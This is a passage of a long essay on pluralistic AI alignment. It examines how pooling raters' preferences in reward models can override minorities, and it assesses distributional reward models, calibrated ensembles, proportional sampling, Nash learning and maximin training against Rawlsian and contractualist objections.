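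In this case the method discards 70% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this general kind, which trains the policy directly without a separate reward model, must discard every disagreement to be sure of finding the right policy with enough data. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train individual reward models first and then average them.

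These methods address the complaint that pooling adds up raters' judgments badly. Even a method that worked perfectly would still recommend the joke that demeans five people, because its total is higher by 500.

### Protection outside the score

The premise that training supplies no other justification doesn't account for what companies do besides fitting scores, such as writing rules and training models to refuse certain requests, as with DeepMind's ban on financial advice. A rule against revealing private addresses protects each resident, no matter how many users want to see the addresses.

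Some researchers want such rules to take priority. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers set a non-negotiable floor, and they accept that it would exclude many preferences people actually have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a model that generates copyrighted stories. They suggest that Scanlon's contractualism could justify giving the copyright holders a veto, because mutual respect requires taking claims of ownership seriously. These proposals show how a developer could meet the demand for a justification, but not that any company has done so.

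A rule protects people reliably only if the developer applies it before comparing scores, by excluding every response that breaks it. If breaking the rule instead subtracts 5 points, a response that the reward model scores 6 points above its rivals still wins, so enough approval can override the rule.

Rules also tend to deal with serious harms that somebody foresaw. A chatbot that leaves out the Pell Grant hasn't said anything forbidden. To protect the student, the company would have needed a rule requiring the chatbot to mention financial aid, and it would have written that rule only if it already knew about her claim. The company is supposed to learn about such claims from ratings.

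A defender of pooling can also say that a decision may be justifiable even if nobody has justified it, as when users disagree mildly about a chatbot's tone. But the pooled score would have favoured the larger group even if the minority had faced a serious loss. Similarly, people have reason to object to a judge's method if it ignores the evidence, even when it leads to the right verdict.

The premise is therefore true of the pooled score taken alone, but it may be false of a company's training as a whole, depending on whether the company checks for serious claims elsewhere and gives priority to any it finds.

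### Whether Rawls's argument reaches a company's product

Rawls wrote his principles of justice for the "basic structure" of society, meaning how its main institutions distribute rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. He warned that they might not suit private associations. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) criticises researchers for applying the principles to machine learning anyway. On this view, principles for a society's institutions are not a guide to how an engineer should act, and Rawls also designed his for an ideal society.

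Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, answers that the basic structure is a composite of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology work together, and that AI increasingly shapes how these systems operate. On this view, egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI when companies or governments deploy it in these systems. These norms require AI to meet a standard of public justification and to support citizens' rights.

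The argument is convincing for some uses and weak for others. A chatbot that many families rely on for college admissions affects who gets an education, the sort of effect Rawls had in mind. One that writes birthday poems isn't part of the basic structure, even if the same company trained it on the same scores. An unhappy user can also switch to a competitor, but that helps her less if the competitors pool ratings in the same way. Bashir, in *some notes on value alignment*, separately worries that Gabriel says little about who would control the procedures for choosing fair principles. If the company controls them, the people it needs to justify itself to may have no way to challenge its answer.

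The separateness objection depends less on this dispute than it may seem. Rawls used it to criticise utilitarianism, and it isn't one of the principles he designed for institutions. Nozick and Scanlon applied versions of it to how individuals treat each other, and Smart's dentist example doesn't involve an institution. If it would be wrong for a person to hurt Jones merely because Robinson gains more, the same criticism applies to a private company. Gabriel's argument is needed for stronger conclusions, such as that a chatbot must do as well as possible for its least advantaged users.

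### Conflicts that a shared answer creates

Philosophers usually test the separateness objection on cases where not everyone can get what they want. Connie has enough antidote for only one person, and the television station must either interrupt the match or leave Jones in pain. A chatbot, however, can give different people different answers. Giving everyone the same answer may create a conflict and then settle it in favour of the larger group.

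Private preferences about style are the clearest case. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Under these assumptions, pooling narrowly ranks the medium summary first, although two of the three groups strongly prefer something else. Correct averaging would choose the short or the long summary, and one group would then get 4 while the others got nothing. If each group got the length it wanted, the average would be 3 and no group would be worse off.

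*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this kind of drawback as a loss of option value. It compares a model trained on one fixed weighting of objectives with an ideal system that keeps a full menu of responses and chooses among them after learning which weighting applies. The trained model does well when the objective is stable and the reward matches it, but training has already discarded responses that a different objective would require.

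A utilitarian would also object to the single summary, because it wastes utility. So where a conflict is avoidable, the complaint against pooling doesn't need the separateness of persons. The complaint is also harder to answer, because the company can't tell group A that its loss was necessary for other people's gain when the others could have had that gain anyway.

Pooling doesn't always force a shared answer. A reward model scores a response to a particular prompt, so if the user asks for a short summary, or the student mentions her family's income, raters can take that into account and the model can learn from their judgments. The conflict arises when the relevant fact isn't in the prompt. The chatbot could then ask a question, or the company could store information about the user, which would reduce the user's privacy. Sometimes adding a sentence to the shared answer is enough, such as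 a note that low-income students may qualify for a grant, which would take most readers only a few seconds to read.

Public answers are different because everyone reads the same words. If a city asks a chatbot to write a plaque for a disputed monument, somebody will dislike the text. Here the conflict is real, so the defences of summing and of majority rule become relevant again, along with the objections to them.

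Other answers are given privately but also affect the public. A chatbot might please every user by telling each one what she would like to hear about who won an election. Gârbacea argues that factual accuracy must stay the same for everyone, and that personalised answers about contested values require transparency and user control. Her test is whether a behaviour mainly affects the person who asked for it, as tone does, or affects other people as well. If everyone gets a different account of events, people have less common ground for public debate, and it is harder to hold the company responsible for its models' answers. Shared answers also have risks. Gârbacea cites research by Abdulhai and colleagues in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after people had used language models extensively.

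Giving each user what she wants doesn't prevent harm to third parties. Suppose a user asks for a humiliating message to send to a former partner. A model that follows the user's preferences will write it. A pooled reward model may do better, because it includes the judgments of raters who object on the partner's behalf, but enough raters who find the message funny could outweigh them. The partner is neither a user nor a rater, so neither model reliably protects her. Gârbacea would make protection from such harm universal, whatever users prefer, which requires a rule that neither one user's wishes nor a majority of raters can override.

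## Reward models that keep a distribution of judgments

A pooled reward model can give the same low score to an answer that mildly annoys everyone and to one that annoys most people but matters a great deal to a few. Distributional reward models are meant to preserve this difference by giving each response a spread of scores, or several scores, instead of one. A developer using one might at least notice that answers about the Pell Grant divide people before deciding how the chatbot should handle them.

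### A spread for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed two models of this kind. One outputs an average score μ for each response and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely scores vary around the average. It assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. When a rater prefers a to b, training lowers the loss

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The Φ term gives the probability that a score drawn from a's curve is higher than one drawn from b's. If a's average is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, a wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, it wins only 59% of the time. This model can therefore fit a close split with either similar averages or widely varying opinions, whereas the Bradley-Terry model can fit it only by moving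 the two scores closer together.

A bell curve has a single peak, so it describes a response that half the raters love and half hate as one that most of them find middling. The other design avoids this by fixing a row of evenly spaced score levels, u₁ to uₙ, and giving each response a probability for each level. The loss when a rater prefers a to b is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) w(i, j)

where w(i, j) is 1 if uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal, and 0 if uᵢ is lower. The sum is the total probability of the combinations in which a comes out ahead, with ties counting half.

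Both losses treat the scores for responses a and b as independent, as if different people had given them, so the model doesn't learn which opinions belong to the same person. Suppose half the raters score a at 10 and b at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Even if the model learned the spread of scores for each response perfectly, it would imply that a quarter of raters love both responses and another quarter hate both, though no rater does either.

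Siththaranjan and colleagues measure how much disagreement the model picks up by calculating its explained variance. This is the variance of the average scores across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the typical variance within a response. A value of 1 would mean that the response alone determines its score. Their original 2023 experiment used Anthropic's data, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The bell-curve model's explained variance was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. For the model with score levels, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

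The drop shows that the method can detect an unlabelled conflict. The absolute values mean less, since the two designs gave 0.89 and 0.63 for the same data. More importantly, the hidden factor was the goal raters followed, not who they were. One person could have produced both halves of the data by following each instruction in turn. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reward model can recover the views of different persons.

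### Whether the spread can be trusted

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone don't determine the bell curves. The predicted choices stay the same if you add a constant to every average, or if you multiply all the averages and standard deviations by the same number. For example, a 70-30 split fits a gap of 5.2 between the averages with a combined spread of 10 as well as it fits a gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1. Because raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier could differ between prompts, so a wider spread on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree more about it.

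Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of "yes" answers, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 50% find it good, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 60% find it acceptable and 50% find it good, the average is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 4.

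This would be useful information about people if people had supplied the labels, but in the experiments the labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek language models. A machine's rating of an answer can't show how many people find it unacceptable. The labels did improve accuracy. For one model trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 80.4% on the RewardBench benchmark, though only from 57.7% to 58.2% on another benchmark, PPE-P. But these benchmarks test whether a model picks the better response, and a model could do that well even if its spread of judgments didn't match how people disagree.

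A direct test needs several people's ratings of the same response. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Diffusion Reward Models*, on a model that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of scores. The model starts from random noise and, guided by the prompt and response, refines it into a score in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which may form several clusters. The version they tested learned from ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, which provide a fixed scale that comparisons lack.

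In the test data, people rated responses from 0 to 4. Their helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of responses, and 24% of responses received both low and high ratings. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the diffusion model's scores matched each response's ratings, and compared the model with a baseline that always predicted the dataset's overall mix of ratings. The model came closer than the baseline on all three measures for helpfulness, but on only one for correctness.

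The model also produced more clusters where people disagreed more. For helpfulness, it produced separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were at most one point apart, and for 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. It therefore tracks disagreement across many responses but is unreliable for any particular one.

Even an accurate spread of ratings wouldn't show why people disagree. Ratings of correctness differed by two points or more for 42% of responses, almost as often as ratings of helpfulness did. Some of those disagreements presumably come from mistakes about facts, like the one between the three nurses.

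### Several reward functions in the raters' proportions

Instead of attaching a spread to each response, a developer can fit several complete reward functions, each of which ranks all the responses to every prompt, as one consistent rater might. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each function a weight and require the functions to split as the raters do. Let p* be the share of raters who prefer a to b, and p̂ the total weight of the functions that score a higher. The set of functions, which they call an ensemble, is ε-pairwise calibrated if

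average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting model. If 70% of raters prefer a, one function that prefers a, with weight 0.7, and another that prefers b, with weight 0.3, match them exactly.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many raters there are. This is because we could choose k raters at random and give their own reward functions equal weights. The squared difference between p* and the share of them who prefer a would then average p*(1 − p*)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 functions, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

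A developer can't do this, because she never sees any rater's complete reward function. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt where the developer knows every share, so there is probably no fast general method. They therefore build ensembles step by step, training one reward model on the raters' shares, training the next on the remaining errors, adjusting the weights, and repeating.

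The experiments used four datasets, with eight reward models each, and compared the ensembles with the best possible single function that always sides with the majority. In all four datasets, ensembles of only two to four functions matched the split among raters on new prompts more closely than that baseline, and the improvement tapered off at around six functions. The functions also ranked responses differently from each other.

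This is an easy standard to beat, however, because a function that always sides with the majority treats a 60-40 split as 100-0. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores could match the split exactly, since they predict what share of raters will prefer a response. The ensemble's advantage is that each function can train its own policy, so the minority's view can survive the later stage in which a small β would otherwise erase it. The evidence about people is also weaker than the use of four datasets suggests. In one, PersonalLLM, the "raters" were computer models, and two others had only about four people per comparison, so a single careless answer could change a unanimous verdict into a 75-25 split.

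Halpern and colleagues worry that an ensemble might include functions that favour behaviour most raters would strongly reject. They prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree with raters far more often than the best single function does, with some loss of calibration. This could also remove the views of the people the separateness objection is about. Suppose the same 20% of raters disagree with the other 80% on every pair. The minority's function disagrees with a randomly chosen rater 80% of the time, and the majority's function 20% of the time. If the developer removes any function that disagrees more than three times as often as the best one, only the majority's function is left. The rule measures only how unusual a view is, so it treats a bigot's view the same as a low-income student's.

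### How many disagree, but not who

Halpern and colleagues don't claim that their functions belong to actual people. Once a developer drops the raters' identities, only the share who prefer each response in each pair is left, and infinitely many populations can produce the same shares. Here are two populations that differ in their favourites:

- In the first, half the raters rank a first, b second and c third, and the other half rank them c, b, a.
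- In the second, half rank them b, a, c, and the other half rank them c, a, b.

Both populations split 50-50 on every pair, but a is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second.

For the compensation reading, it matters more whether the same people keep losing. Suppose 100 raters split 70-30 on each of two prompts. The same 30 people might lose both times, or 30 might lose on the first prompt and a different 30 on the second, while 40 never lose. An ensemble of two functions weighted 0.7 and 0.3 fits these shares perfectly, and so does an ensemble of three weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first implies a permanent minority and the second implies that people take turns losing, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

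Halpern and colleagues see the lack of identities as partly an advantage. They argue that people's preferences change with context and that two people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so sorting raters into fixed groups could misrepresent them too. An ensemble also needs no personal data. These are good reasons to doubt demographic labels, but a rater may still want to know whether her losses on one question are made up for on others. Finding out requires linking her judgments to each other, even if nobody records her name.

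These models therefore best answer the fungibility reading of the objection. Like a published vote count, they record that 30% of the judgments went the other way, so a loss that others outweighed still shows up as a loss. But keeping the count doesn't justify any particular decision, and the count would be the same if one wavering person had made the judgments on 100 different days. How well the models answer the rest of the objection depends on how the developer uses the count.

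### Scoring cautiously

One option is to score each response by the low end of its distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile, the score that 99% of the distribution lies above, to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, and the model with score levels did so for 32.1% when it used average scores. With the 1% quantile, its rate fell to 13.4%, and it judged the helpfulness of answers to harmless prompts as accurately as before. The low quantile helps because a jailbroken answer scores well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness, and the quantile reflects the bad score.

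Later evidence of a benefit is weaker. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the average when choosing among several answers, which raised their benchmark scores by less than 0.4 percentage points. Fang and colleagues found that choosing by lower quantiles gave better answers, but they used another reward model to measure answer quality.

A person who doesn't know how an answer will turn out for her may sensibly avoid risks. This is the usual defence of penalising answers with a wide spread of judgments. When the spread comes from different people, the defence can be read as conflating them. A company that penalises answers because people disagree about them treats a whole population's opinions as one person's uncertainty. Rawls criticised utilitarianism for the same step from one person to a population, though utilitarianism sums gains and losses rather than avoiding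 risk.

A better defence is that cautious scoring resembles Nagel's procedure, because it is meant to avoid answers that anyone finds terrible. But it can still fail the person with the strongest objection, as the financial-aid example shows. Suppose the company knows the spread exactly. An answer that omits the grant is worth 0 to everyone, while one that mentions it is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant has the higher average, but its 1% quantile is −1, which is below 0, so the chatbot leaves the grant out.

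The outcome also depends on which answer counts as zero. If the answer with the grant is worth 0 to everyone, then leaving the grant out is worth 1 to most users and −10 to the rest. The 1% quantile for leaving it out is now −10, so the chatbot mentions the grant, though nobody's preferences have changed. Comparisons between these two answers can't determine which zero is right, because the bell-curve loss depends only on the sum of their variances, and not on which answer people value differently. As with maximin, protecting the students requires knowing how badly off they are without the information.

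A quantile can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose the joke pleases 1,000 people by 1 unit each and hurts five people by 100 units each. Those five are about 0.5% of the total, so the 1% quantile of the true distribution is +1, and the joke passes. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation has a 1% quantile of about −16, which would block the joke. But if those five people enjoyed the joke by 100 units each instead, the bell curve would still give it a cautious score of about −15, although everyone likes it, because a few extreme values widen the curve whether they are positive or negative.

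### Showing several answers

A chatbot can also show people the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate policy on each function in the ensemble, collecting an answer from each, and either presenting the range or merging the answers into one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the term "Overton pluralism" for the aim of representing the range of views people hold.

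Including both answers suits the financial-aid case very well, since adding a line about grants to the usual advice reaches the student without the chatbot needing to know who is poor. The company can justify that to each user, and no one suffers a loss that needs compensation. The conflation reading of the objection barely applies either, since the response includes both answers because different people need different things.

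The method works only if the ensemble contains a function that favours the grant answer, and a small ensemble may not. Generating many different answers doesn't solve this, as Wu and Bodhwani warn, because the answers may not cover views people really hold. Showing several answers sometimes doesn't help either, since a demeaning joke still demeans people as the third of five options, and a city's plaque has room for only one text. Halpern and colleagues accept that for highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reflecting the population's views.

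### Sampling in proportion

If the chatbot has to give a single answer, it can pick at random, in proportion to the number of people who prefer each one. Wu and Bodhwani call the aim of matching a population's response frequencies distributional pluralism. In the financial-aid example, the chatbot would mention the grant to 20% of users. If it doesn't know which users have low incomes, the results compare with the alternatives as follows:

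| What the chatbot does | High-income users who get the answer they prefer | Low-income users who do | All users who do | Average gain over never mentioning the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| Samples in proportion | 80% | 20% | 68% | 0.24 |
| Always mentions the grant | 0% | 100% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Gives each user the answer she prefers (requires knowing who she is) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |

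Sampling satisfies fewer users than majority choice because it often gives people the answer meant for somebody else. It does slightly more good on average than majority choice, since the few students who hear about the grant gain so much, but much less good than always mentioning the grant.

Unlike cautious scoring, sampling makes sense only if the disagreement is between people, since a single wavering rater would do better with the answer she picks most often. So the usual argument for sampling passes the conflation test. But sampling also turns raters' careless judgments into bad answers. On questions of fact where Condorcet's theorem applies, sampling is worse than a majority vote because one random rater is less reliable than the majority.

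Sampling also lets the minority's judgments shape some of what the chatbot writes. This answers the fungibility reading, and over many questions it gives a permanent minority some of the responses it favours. How much this helps depends on what people lose. A student needs to hear about the grant only once, and if she asks ten related questions, with a 20% chance each time, she has an 89% chance of hearing about it. Someone whom a joke demeans gets no comparable benefit from the occasions when the chatbot doesn't tell it. With 1,000 people in favour and five against, the chatbot would tell the joke 99.5% of the time.

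A model can also get the overall proportions right while being wrong about individuals. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, one of which prefers option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the correct 50-50 split for the whole population. Similarly, a chatbot could mention the grant in exactly 20% of its conversations, but mostly to wealthy students.

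Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use only anonymous comparisons to sample responses roughly in proportion to the share of raters who like each one best. For each response, they find the pairing in which it does worst. The share of raters who prefer it in that pairing caps the share who like it best, because raters choose their favourite in every pairing. The policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its cap. With two responses, this reproduces the raters' split exactly. In the earlier example, 60% of raters liked a best, 30% liked b best and 10% liked c best. The caps are 60%, 40% and 10%, so the policy gives the three responses 55%, 36% and 9% of the time.

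This works less well when the comparisons don't identify the raters. In the two populations where every pair splits 50-50, all three caps are 50%, so each response appears a third of the time, including the one that nobody likes best. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M possible responses, no method based on such comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share. That limit is two thirds with three responses and a tenth with 20.

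They also prove that no method can both guarantee each group a fixed fraction of its share and always choose a response that beats every other one head to head. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, their policy recommended every film at least 49% as often as people ranked it first, while standard training never recommended some people's favourites. But their policy's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training. The benefit was less clear with a language model. On questions where groups wanted answers at different levels of expertise, the guaranteed fraction was 14%, compared with 13% for direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1 compared the responses in place of people.

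Kim and colleagues count only first choices, so the strength of anyone's preference still has no effect.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback also produces a mixture of answers in some cases, which can make it look like a way of sharing influence. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward score with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for the policy π that does best against its strongest rival π′:

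π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither of two competing policies can do better by changing. No other policy can win more than half of its comparisons against the solution policy.

The equilibrium is a mixture when majority preferences form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, with convenient numbers added, 30% of people care only that the chatbot gives answer 2 rather than answer 1. Another 35% care only that it gives 1 rather than 3, and the remaining 35% care only that it gives 3 rather than 2. A pooled score would put answer 1 slightly ahead, and training without a penalty for drifting would then produce only that answer. The Nash policy gives answers 1 and 2 35% of the time each and answer 3 the other 30%. Munos and colleagues see this as better aligned with people's diversity, and it does avoid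 settling everything by a tiny difference in scores. These percentages match the sizes of the groups, but this isn't proportional representation, because the 30% group has no particular liking for answer 3.

With only two possible answers, Nash learning follows the majority. If 80% of users prefer not to hear about the grant, the equilibrium policy never mentions it, and the same would be true at 51%. The outvoted students' preferences don't affect what the chatbot writes, and students who always lose get nothing in return. The only justification that can be offered to them is that no other policy would win a majority. This justification doesn't treat society as one person, but it has the same limits as any defence of majority rule and doesn't address what a particular student loses.

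### Lotteries and the strength of claims

Sampling has a moral defence that doesn't depend on matching percentages. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, a lottery gives each an equal chance. If one claim is stronger, the person who has it should get a better chance, but the other should still get some chance. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, applies this view to AI and concludes that fair systems need some randomness. It argues that the case is stronger for AI systems because of their scale and their similarity to each other. If every company follows the same fixed rule, the same person may lose everywhere, whereas separate draws would give her a chance of winning somewhere.

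This is the defence of sampling closest to the justifiability reading, because it starts from what each person is owed. The company can tell someone who loses that her claim counted for its full strength in the draw. She may reply that a chance of help isn't help, which is the compensation reading's objection to any single lottery. Her reply is strongest when the claims are very unequal. Few people would accept a draw that occasionally left Jones in pain so that viewers could watch the football, even if it gave each viewer only a tiny chance of winning.

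Broome's principle also doesn't support sampling in proportion to the number of raters. In the financial-aid example, suppose the strength of a person's claim corresponds to what she stands to gain or lose. The 20 students then have claims of 10 each, and the other 80 users have claims of 1 each. If each person's chance of deciding the answer is proportional to her claim, the students win with probability 200/280, or 71%, instead of 20%. To run that lottery, a company would need to know how strong people's claims are, which it can't learn from the raters' shares.

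The case for a lottery is strongest when a good is scarce, as with Connie's single dose of antidote. Information about a grant isn't scarce, since the chatbot can tell one student and still tell another. A company that draws lots over who hears about the grant is rationing something it could give to every student who needs it, and its only excuse is that it can't identify those students.

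## Separate reward models for groups and for individuals

If a company wants low-income students to hear about the Pell Grant, without choosing at random who is told, it has to learn who prefers what. It can record which rater made each comparison, fit a reward model to each group of raters or to each rater, and choose openly how to combine the models.

### Raising the lowest group's score

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which presents the best-known method for groups, begins with the effect of pooling on a small group. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that picks a certain response 90% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that picks it 30% of the time. A pooled model predicts a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, which is 12 percentage points too low for the larger group and 48 too high for the smaller one.

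Chakraborty and colleagues prove that each group loses some reward under the pooled policy, compared with a policy trained for that group alone. With two groups, the loss is at least a fixed multiple of

d × (1 − η)

where d is the distance between the groups' choice probabilities (0.6 in the example) and η is the group's share of the raters. The minimum loss therefore grows as a group gets smaller or more unusual.

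They call this an impossibility result, but a similar limit applies to any shared policy. If two groups have different ideal policies, no single policy can be ideal for both, however the developer trains it. The theorem gives a reason to worry about how pooling affects small groups, but it doesn't settle how a developer should divide the unavoidable loss.

The method itself has two stages. The developer first sorts the raters, after deciding how many groups there should be and giving each a rough reward model. The sorting alternates between two steps:

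1. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all her recorded choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.

Suppose a rater made three comparisons. One model gives her choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.34 and 0.18, so she joins the first model's group. This requires no demographic labels, but the developer must know which comparisons came from the same person.

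The developer then trains a single policy π to maximise

(the lowest group's average score under π) − β × (the KL divergence from the starting model)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the policy to raise that score. It averages over prompts before comparing groups, so a group's gains on some prompts can offset its losses on others. This fits the compensation reading of the objection.

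In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters preferred film reviews with a positive tone and 20% preferred short ones. Standard training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Neither group objected to what the other wanted, so the experiment doesn't test a real conflict, but it does show that pooling can neglect a minority even when serving it would make the majority almost no worse off.

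In a larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 simulate the raters. When two groups were equally large, a pooled reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the pooled model predicted 72% of its choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. The sorting procedure put every simulated rater in the right group within about four rounds.

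GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu 2 on a small set of 50 prompts. For one pair of groups, the maximin policy won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A pooled policy trained on a ten-to-one split won 55% and 45%. But the maximin policy seems to have learned from equally large groups, so the fairer comparison is with a pooled policy trained on an equal split. That policy won 56% and 52%, which reduces the maximin policy's lead by the second group's standards from 15 points to 8.

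Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the method worked less well for the minority once it supplied less than about 20% of the data. The minority's reward model had learned from too few comparisons, so maximin training was optimizing a poor estimate of what the group wanted. The paper's solution is to learn a set of features from everybody's comparisons and fit only the weights on those features separately for each group. This increased win rates by up to 20% over the original method.

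Mukherjee and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose scores imply the most even spread of responses. Such scores barely distinguish one response from another. The group the algorithm treats as worst off may therefore be the one that cares least, or whose members contradict themselves most.

Group Robust Preference Optimization has a similar problem. It trains the policy directly on comparisons and minimises the largest training loss of any group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* points out that a group below the maximum can still be far from its own best result. Suppose one group's raters choose at random, so their loss can never fall below 0.69. A second group picks the same response 95% of the time, so its loss could be as low as 0.20. If the policy implied a 50-50 split for the second group,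 that group's loss would also be 0.69, and reducing it would not improve the objective because the first group's loss would keep the maximum at 0.69.

### Groups that keep their data, and groups that overlap

Newer methods try to help the worst-served group without ignoring the others. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) does this in a federated setting, where each group scores the model's responses on its own computers and sends the developer only the scores. The developer keeps a running average h, between 0 and 1, of each group's past scores and gives the group a weight proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1). Two groups with averages of 0.8 and 0.7 would get weights of 27% and 73%, whereas strict maximin would consider only the second.

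The groups were countries in one dataset and American demographic groups in another. On three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, the adaptive weights raised the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with plain averaging, and they usually gave a higher overall average than maximin. One exception was the smallest model on the American data, which averaged 0.78 with adaptive weights and 0.82 with maximin.

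These scores measure how closely the model reproduces a group's answers to multiple-choice survey questions, which another model predicted. A score of 1 always means a perfect match, so the groups' scores are on the same scale. But a perfect match only means that the model reproduces the group's opinions, which is different from giving the group's members what they need.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* drops the requirement that everyone share a policy. The company knows some facts about each user and can vary its answers accordingly. This is easy if the groups don't overlap, but a young woman who works from home belongs to at least three groups and can receive only one answer. Training a policy for every combination of ten groups could require more than a thousand policies. The paper's algorithm instead keeps one policy per group and blends the policies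 of the groups a user belongs to. After each comparison, it adjusts the policies and weights of all the rater's groups.

With enough data, the method gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. In the earlier example, each group's distortion would be at most 2.34, measured against the best single policy for that group. The data required grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it doubles when the smallest group is half as large. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response, and the limit on drift allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

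The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, drawing one simulated comparison from each person's ratings. They looked at six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age, expertise and working from home. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with Nash learning on the whole population. Serving the four coffees equally often gave 1.12, so the worst-served group ended up further from its own best result under Nash learning than when preferences were ignored. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of sixteen personas, and the corresponding figures were 1.07 for the method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

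The human evidence therefore comes from coffee ratings, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of those ratings. A company would also have to know which groups each user belongs to when it answers her.

### Whether maximin over groups is Rawls's rule

Maximin is closely associated with Rawls, whose difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Chakraborty and colleagues instead cite Amartya Sen's work on social choice. They are right not to invoke Rawls, because their rule differs from his in what it measures, what it governs and whom it protects.

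Rawls identified the least advantaged by their share of primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people need whatever their aims are. Reward scores measure how well an answer suits a group. Suppose some wealthy users find fault with nearly everything a chatbot writes, while some low-income students are easy to please. If the wealthy users' scores are lower for every response, maximin training serves them first. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine several reward functions, describes the same effect, in which a reward that is lower than the others everywhere largely determines the policy. Rawls's measure would identify the students as the least advantaged, regardless of how they rated the answers.

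Rawls also meant the difference principle for a society's basic institutions, so it is more relevant to a chatbot that helps decide who can pay for college than to the tone of film reviews.

Giving each group its own reward model doesn't fully answer the separateness objection, which is about individual persons. The model still pools the comparisons of everyone in the group, so one member's judgment can cancel another's.

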